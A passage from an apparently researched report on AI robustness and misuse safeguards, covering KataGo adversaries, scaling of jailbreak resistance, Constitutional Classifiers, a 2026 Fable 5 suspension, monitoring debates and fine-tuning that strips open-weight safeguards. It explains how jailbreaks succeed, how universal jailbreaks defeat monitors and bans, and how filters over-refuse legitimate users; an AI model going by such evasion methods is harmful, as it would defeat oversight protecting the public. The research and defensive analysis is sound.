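KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause might instead be its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games with the same kind of trick. This leaves self-play as the most likely cause, though nobody has proved it.

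### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

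Over the next year, Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo and built their own defence by alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The table gives results for adversaries that the researchers trained or adapted for each version. The second December 2023 result comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version | Positions examined per move | Games lost |
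|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The later versions are not necessarily weaker than the May 2023 one, since each faced a different adversary. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, one new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096.

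In the nine-round experiment, learning to resist attacks took only an eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. But the training carried over poorly to new attacks. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had seen, then lost to rings of another shape. To a human player, the rings are all much the same, and a novice who hears about the trick can avoid every version of it.

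KataGo's failure shows that superhuman skill is not enough for robustness. It is weaker evidence about language models, which, unlike KataGo, can read a description of an attack and might apply what they learn to cases they have never seen.

### Size alone

The most systematic test of this on language models is FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024). It covered ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. FAR.AI turned most of these into two-answer classifiers, so that judging an attack's success would not depend on opinions about what is harmful. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. The attacker could add a short string of tokens, usually to the end of the text. The attack success rate was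 the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model got wrong after it.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference. FAR.AI's earlier write-up, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, found that chance variation in training could matter more than doubling a model's size. Even copies of one model saved at slightly different points near the end of training differed a lot in robustness.

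Howe and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests, and found that size helped more consistently than it had with the classifiers. Unlike the classifiers, the chatbots had already had safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones had learned more from it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also measured the attacker's compute, counting the arithmetic operations needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chatbots on half of a set of harmful requests. The table compares GCG with a low-compute attack that puts the request into ready-made templates.

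| Model size | Operations for GCG (trillions) | Operations for templates (trillions) | Template success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but most of that increase came from the model's size rather than its robustness. Nearly all of GCG's compute goes to running the target model, and the largest model here is about 15 times the size of the smallest. The attack would therefore have needed nearly 15 times as much compute even if the larger model had been just as easy to fool. Robustness did improve somewhat, since GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. However, the larger model was barely harder to attack with templates.

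Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open-weight chatbots from five developers, with between 3 and 14 billion weights. They concluded that size does not predict robustness, but the study is too small to show whether it does. Larger models tended to be less vulnerable, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with only seven models a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant.

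The differences between developers are easier to see. Mistral 7B gave at least partly harmful answers to 62.0% of prompts, Qwen2.5 7B to 29.2% and Llama 3 8B to 17.2%, although the three are nearly the same size. These rates come from an AI judge that nobody has fully checked against human labels. It rated only 2.6% of all answers fully harmful. An earlier, rule-based judge made Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 8B, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

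### What ten times the compute buys

Attackers got much more regular returns from extra computing power than defenders got from extra size. When Howe and colleagues plotted attack success against the attacker's compute, the points fell close to a straight line. Both axes of the plot are unusual. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by ten. The vertical axis shows the logit of the success rate, which is the logarithm of the odds. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. A straight line on this plot means that

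p / (1 − p) = k × Cᵃ

where C is the attacker's compute, a is the slope of the line and k is a constant. In plain words, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. A hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds by ten. An attack that starts at a 2% success rate reaches 17% with a hundred times the compute, 67% with ten thousand times and 95% with a million times. Along this line, more compute always raises the success rate. This also suggests that a developer could test attacks that use little compute and extrapolate to attacks that use more, as long as the line stays straight.

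On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. They were also more robust to small changes in the attack. After training against strings at the end of a text, the larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared slightly earlier, but no model was reliably robust when it appeared at the beginning.

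Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They compared the attacker's compute with the defender's on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that the attacker has to double their compute each time the defender does. The slopes were below 1 for every model size, so the attacker needed less than double to maintain the same success rate.

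Suppose, again as an illustration, that the slope is 0.6. If the defender uses ten times as much compute, the attacker needs 10^0.6, or about four times as much, to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also uses ten times as much has 2.5 times the compute needed. With the earlier attack slope of 0.5, this raises the success rate from 2% to about 3.1%, so the attacker gains slightly more from the tenfold increase than the defender does. If the slope were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the attacker would need about 16 times as much compute to stay at 2%, and the success rate would fall to about 1.6% when both sides use ten times as much.

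In an earlier version of the study by Howe and colleagues, the defender also used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the attacker. The adversarial training they plotted took between about one ten-thousandth and one hundredth of the compute used for a model's original training, while an attack on a single text took between about one hundred-millionth and one millionth. That ratio overstates the defender's burden, because adversarial training is done once to protect every input, whereas this attack had to be repeated for each text. A reusable jailbreak would remove that advantage for the defender.

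The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that for large enough models, attacking them could eventually take more compute than defending them. That is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers, and a similar extrapolation for image classifiers predicted a ceiling on robustness. Training models against attacks on their internal activations, instead of against GCG, might also help the defender because those attacks are faster.

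### Reasoning before answering

A model can also use more computing power when it answers. KataGo does this by examining more positions per move, which helped somewhat. The adversary that won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

For language models, the equivalent is a longer chain of thought. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence that this can reliably improve robustness. Newer results are less uniform. In 2026, a researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, first with reasoning turned off or down where possible, then with it set to high. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and counted the jailbreak as successful only when an AI judge gave the answer full marks for specific,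 usable help.

Reasoning cut the jailbreak success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5, and from about 20% to zero on the newer Kimi K3. In at least 86% of cases, K3's reasoning explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. This is better evidence that reasoning improves robustness than the earlier comparison between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because here the same model answered with and without reasoning.

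Reasoning didn't make Gemini 2.5 Pro more robust, because the model used it to work out a more detailed harmful answer. It did make Gemini 3 and 3.1 more robust, so Google may have changed how it trains models to reason about safety. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that something is wrong, but the model must also be inclined to refuse.

Reasoning can also help a filter block jailbreaks. The interface for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked 114 of the 179 jailbroken requests when the model didn't reason and all 179 when it did, probably because a monitor was checking the chain of thought. All these results come from one static prompt, run once on each request.

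### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Attackers increasingly use language models to write jailbreaks, so the gap in capability between the attacking model and its target may matter more than the target's capability alone. If a target becomes safe once it is clearly more capable than the attacking model, the most advanced models would be hard for other models to jailbreak, but they would also be the best tools for jailbreaking less capable ones.

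Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, against three sizes of Qwen2.5. Within ten steps, the attacker succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest target and 97% of requests to each of the other two. Matching the attacker's size therefore gave the target almost no protection. But the experiment did not include a target larger than the attacker, the case that matters most for the leading models.

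A weaker model can still be useful for attacking a stronger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used GCG to find strings that worked on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on Qwen3 8B, a newer model about 16 times the size. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The attack took little compute, but running more steps on the small model soon stopped helping. An attacker trained against a specific target can do much better, as the Go adversary shows. It was far weaker than KataGo at Go, but it had trained specifically against KataGo.

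### Capability or safeguards?

New models are usually both more capable and better protected than old ones, so comparing generations doesn't show which of the two causes any gain in robustness. Davies found that capability scores explained little of the variation in jailbreak resistance, which suggests that safeguards matter more. The results of the 2026 jailbreak test also suggest this. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, never gave a fully harmful answer, whereas the jailbreak often worked on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's interface didn't visibly block any requests, so its resistance probably came from its training.

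Developers can also protect a model after release. In late 2025, Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak with one test prompt, but Grok models resisted that prompt much better in later tests. The models had not become more capable. Their developer may have added general safeguards or just blocked that prompt.

Some training that improves a model's abilities can make it less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. One possible reason is that the last stage rewards correct answers but does little to reinforce refusals.

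Safety training can also help against one kind of attack but not another. An attacker model that rewrote its requests succeeded 98% of the time against the standard version of Qwen3 4B and 75% of the time against a version with extra safety training. But GCG, an attack that uses strings of odd tokens, succeeded more often against the version with extra training, at 67% compared with 36%. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which may be why it didn't protect against GCG.

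Greater ability can also create new weaknesses. Howe and colleagues cite research in which filling a prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better as an attack on larger models, which can take in longer prompts. Gleave expects that enough adversarial training will protect models against meaningless strings of tokens. He is less optimistic about jailbreaks that work like social engineering, by persuading a model to adopt a role. He thinks these could get worse as models learn more of the subtle associations in their training data.

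## How far can safeguards outside the model prevent misuse?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and answer and ban users who attack the model. In one test of Anthropic's filters, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. But filters also block legitimate work, and in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after learning of a much narrower bypass.

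### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers turn the rules into training data as follows:

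1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train the filters on the whole collection.

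A developer who wants to block something new can edit the rules and generate fresh examples, without waiting for real attacks.

One filter reads the request. Another reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the main part of the training loss is

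−Σₜ [ y × log pₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − pₜ) ]

Every token adds to the sum, so the filter does best if it detects a harmful answer early. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by filters, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nine of their 113 reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six questions, but none got all ten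 past the filters. One appeared to, but the researchers found that it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had triggered.

The researchers later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers of protection switched on.

| Protection | Prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
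| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had heavily reworded their questions to get past the filters. The filters still did far more than refusal training to stop the remaining attacks.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version from a smaller model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts from a fixed collection, compared with 14% for the model without filters. But the skilled human attackers, whom the prototype withstood, had not tried to break this version, and the fixed collection was an easier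 test.

### The cheaper version

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a system that was both practical and tested by people. They made three changes.

First, they replaced the separate filters with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This took 50% more compute to run. They then put a filter that needs less compute in front of it. Many false alarms from this first filter are acceptable, because it only passes suspicious conversations to the second filter for a closer check.

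Finally, they replaced the small filter with a *linear probe*, which reads the activations that the model already produces as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it needs little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate filter takes about 8 billion.

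Training a probe to raise the alarm at the right moment is difficult, because many harmful answers have harmless openings. If two answers start with the same words and only one turns harmful, the ordinary loss pushes the estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to

exp(zₜ)

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Text that looks harmless has a low score and hardly counts, so the probe can wait for real evidence. A confident alarm during a harmless answer has a high score and costs a lot.

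In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system used both scores to decide whether to block. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the pair did better than two separate filters. In the table comparing the versions, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

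| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well established. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the last figure comes from a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts working outside these contests have defeated layered filters, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

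Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each of two techniques that attackers had used against the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

### The suspension of Fable 5

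Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only requests in this "safety margin" and not the dangerous ones beyond it.

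Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

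Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had not found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

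The government's reasons are harder to judge. It had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) relays the administration's account that Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision had not gone through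 an interagency review and did not need one.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Four days later, he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

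It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only a static attack that Anthropic had specifically trained the classifier to stop. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

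The dispute was largely about how much harm a bypass has to enable before it counts as a failure. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But it did get past a limit Anthropic had set, and an outsider could reasonably have wondered what else would get past it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low for added capability.

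### The cost to legitimate users

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In biology, the false positives had been worse from the start. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could use the model while researchers refined the filter. Waiting for the refined filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, so users usually still got an answer, but Constantin reports that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

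Biology is hard to filter because the same work can help or harm people. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research, and the text may not reveal their intent.

Anthropic made its 85% cut in biology blocks in August by rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the filter on new data. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work. The filter still blocked fields such as virology, so the model remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic said it had checked that the filter would still generally catch harmful requests, but its announcement included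 no red-team results for the looser filter.

A filter with a low average rate of false positives can still refuse a few people very often. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all traffic blocks one request in 2,000. If one user in 1,000 is a toxicologist, everyone sends the same number of requests, and all the blocked requests come from toxicologists, then half of the toxicologists' requests fail. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2025, when their practical filter raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

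Cybersecurity filters have loosened too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next model in September, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though Anthropic still blocks writing code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon technique had achieved in June.

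### Vetted access

A company can check who is making a request instead of trying to infer their intentions from it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question, but only the researcher is likely to have a post at a research institute that the company can verify. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, to people it has vetted through two programmes. One is for cybersecurity, and the other, developed with the US government, is for the life sciences.

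This approach helps only people who pass the vetting. At launch, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, while other biologists and chemists still had to use weaker models. Vetting also cannot rule out a malicious employee or a stolen account, so a company still has some reason to monitor approved users.

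Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic initially required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, it announced a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it is a weaker safeguard when the customer is the one misusing the model.

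### Does preventing misuse require robust models?

Vetting, monitoring and bans might make robust models unnecessary. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that research on robustness would help prevent catastrophic misuse. Greenblatt agreed that robustness would help, but thought a company could manage catastrophic misuse with models and monitors no more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time.

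Greenblatt's main example is a small group of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon. He assumes that they would need hours of advice, and so would have to ask hundreds or thousands of questions. The company would defend itself like this:

1. It leaves biology out of the main model's training data. Customers who need biology can use a separate model after proving their identity, for example with a passport.
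2. Several different monitors check each conversation with that model. Some see only the question or only the answer, and others see a paraphrase or a random part of the text.
3. Human experts read the conversations that the monitors rate most suspicious.
4. The company permanently bans anyone whom the experts catch attempting misuse or a jailbreak, and reports suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

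The monitors can be quite unreliable because the company needs to catch an attacker only once. Suppose the experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and this includes 5% of a skilled attacker's dangerous ones. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of being caught is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The same formula explains why repeated jailbreak attempts are so effective, but here persistence works against the attacker. The result depends heavily on both numbers, as the table shows.

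| Dangerous queries caught | 10 queries needed | 30 needed | 100 needed | 1,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% | 99.3% |

If the monitors catch 0.5% of dangerous queries instead of 5%, an attacker who needs 100 answers is more likely than not to get them all. The plan also works poorly if an attacker needs only a few good answers. Greenblatt thinks 1 to 30 dangerous queries probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but he says this might be a crux.

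The number of attackers matters as well. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of escaping, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. Under Greenblatt's proposal, the company would have to shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

### When the misses are correlated

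The formula assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each query. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption, because if it gets past the monitors once, it will probably get past them again.

Suppose that 10% of attackers can't disguise their dangerous queries well, and the monitors catch half of those queries. The other 90% share a jailbreak that the monitors never detect. The monitors still catch 5% of dangerous queries on average, as in Greenblatt's example. But if each attacker sends 100 queries, the monitors catch almost everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the chance of catching a given attacker is 10%, not 99.4%.

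Sharma and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they estimated how much their filters would hinder someone building a weapon. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting one at each step. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, it could be close to 100%. They present their estimate, which also gives some credit for partial answers, only as an illustration.

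Greenblatt acknowledges that his plan would fail if a user could consistently jailbreak both the model and its monitors. He doubts that anyone could develop such an attack before the company banned them for their failed attempts. The contests described above don't test this, since participants could keep trying after failing. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. If the company had banned each account after 100 attempts, the 198,000 attempts in that test would have required nearly 2,000 accounts.

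Whether bans would stop a real attacker depends on how hard it is to get another account. Anthropic says companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so a ban without a strict identity check may achieve little. Attackers can also practise on other systems. Greenblatt proposes that testers build a copy of the defences from open models and look for attacks that transfer to the original, and an attacker could do the same.

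Filters that notify users when they block a request make it even easier for attackers to practice. Fable 5 does this, which is fairer to honest users but shows attackers which wordings failed. Greenblatt's monitors would work silently until the ban. Anthropic has used hidden safeguards for a different purpose. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that Fable 5 would quietly become less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but legitimate users affected by mistake may never find out why their answers got worse.

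### Do the monitors need to be robust?

O'Gara replied that Greenblatt's plan still relies on automated monitors, and that it becomes more expensive or less effective if attackers can fool them. The only way to avoid relying on monitors would be for people to read every message. O'Gara estimated what this would cost for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. If a user sends 300 messages a month and each takes 15 seconds to check, a reviewer would need 75 minutes. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, which is nearly the whole subscription. Automated monitors that discarded 99% of messages would cut the cost by 99%, but this would be safe only if attackers could not get their own messages discarded.

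O'Gara and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about whether companies could rely on existing robustness. O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably already catch 5% of dangerous queries with few enough false alarms, but worried that new attacks, especially ones using images, would make monitoring harder. Greenblatt accepted that more robust monitors would help considerably.

Later results support part of each position. Modern filters do far better than Greenblatt required against attacks that people had already written. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the same share that Greenblatt's experts would read, and only about 1.4% of some 7,000 jailbreak attempts got a harmful answer without triggering it. This worked without making the guarded model robust, but the filters did have to be robust, so Anthropic trained them on jailbreaks and automatically generated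 attacks. This suggests that a company can move the problem of robustness from a general-purpose model to a filter with a much narrower job, where it seems easier to solve.

Cybercrime may be harder to monitor than Greenblatt expected. He assumed that models would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper, so serious damage would take a huge number of queries. In that case, he thought, keeping the damage below $100 million might only require stopping criminals from making more than 100,000 queries, provided that models were not massively superhuman at hacking. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a single exploit for widely used software can do great damage, an attacker may need only a few successful queries, and monitors would have few chances to catch the attack.

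## Can safeguards survive when a model's weights are public?

So far, no safeguard has withstood a determined attacker who has the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without external filters, and no company can see their requests or close their account. They can also retrain the model, so built-in safeguards protect against misuse only if retraining cannot easily remove them. This makes open release the strictest test of robustness by default. Developers also cannot fix failures in copies that people have already downloaded.

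### How little retraining it takes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make language models resist harmful fine-tuning. Attackers could consistently undo these protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often within a few dozen, where each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the amount of computing such attacks need as negligible.

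Refusal training often changes little beyond the first words of an answer, so there is not much to undo. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Removing that wrapper takes far less training than teaching the abilities from scratch.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Closed models have the same problem if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) calls the guardrails "illusory" on both the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But a company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect the training examples and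 withdraw the resulting model.

### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training simulates the attack in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, look for weights θ that

minimise E_A [ L_harm( A(θ) ) ] + λ × L_keep(θ)

A is a simulated fine-tuning attack, and A(θ) is the weights it produces. L_harm is small if the model still does badly on hazardous material after the attack. L_keep measures how well the unattacked model does on harmless text, and λ sets the balance between the two. The training algorithm repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, checks what the copy has learned, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

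The formula resembles Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss, except that the attacker changes weights instead of pixels and the loss is averaged over attacks the researchers chose to simulate. The worst-case loss covers every permitted change, but nobody can write down a useful limit on the changes an attacker may make to weights they own.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on a model protected against misuse in biology, and 24 each on similar models for chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps. They usually removed older safeguards, but the researchers' new safeguard withstood many more of them. It did less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks simulated during training.

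O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations by other researchers in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left it out of their own experiments, saying it required a lot of computation and was delicate.

Published results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, describes a "crisis" in evaluation because researchers use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. Many tests also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model, but an attacker may not need to. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined simpler attacks that involve no retraining and concluded that current defences improve baseline safety but do not remove the harmful knowledge learned in pre-training.

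### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent the model from learning the hazardous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous topics, which produced a list of 6,178 terms.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two, and went straight through.
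3. The strong filter discarded all the others. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in a short final phase it first sent them to a small classifier, which rescued about half.
4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained, using 550 billion tokens.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the options together. Guessing would get 25% on every test in the table. The last column is MMLU, the broad exam.

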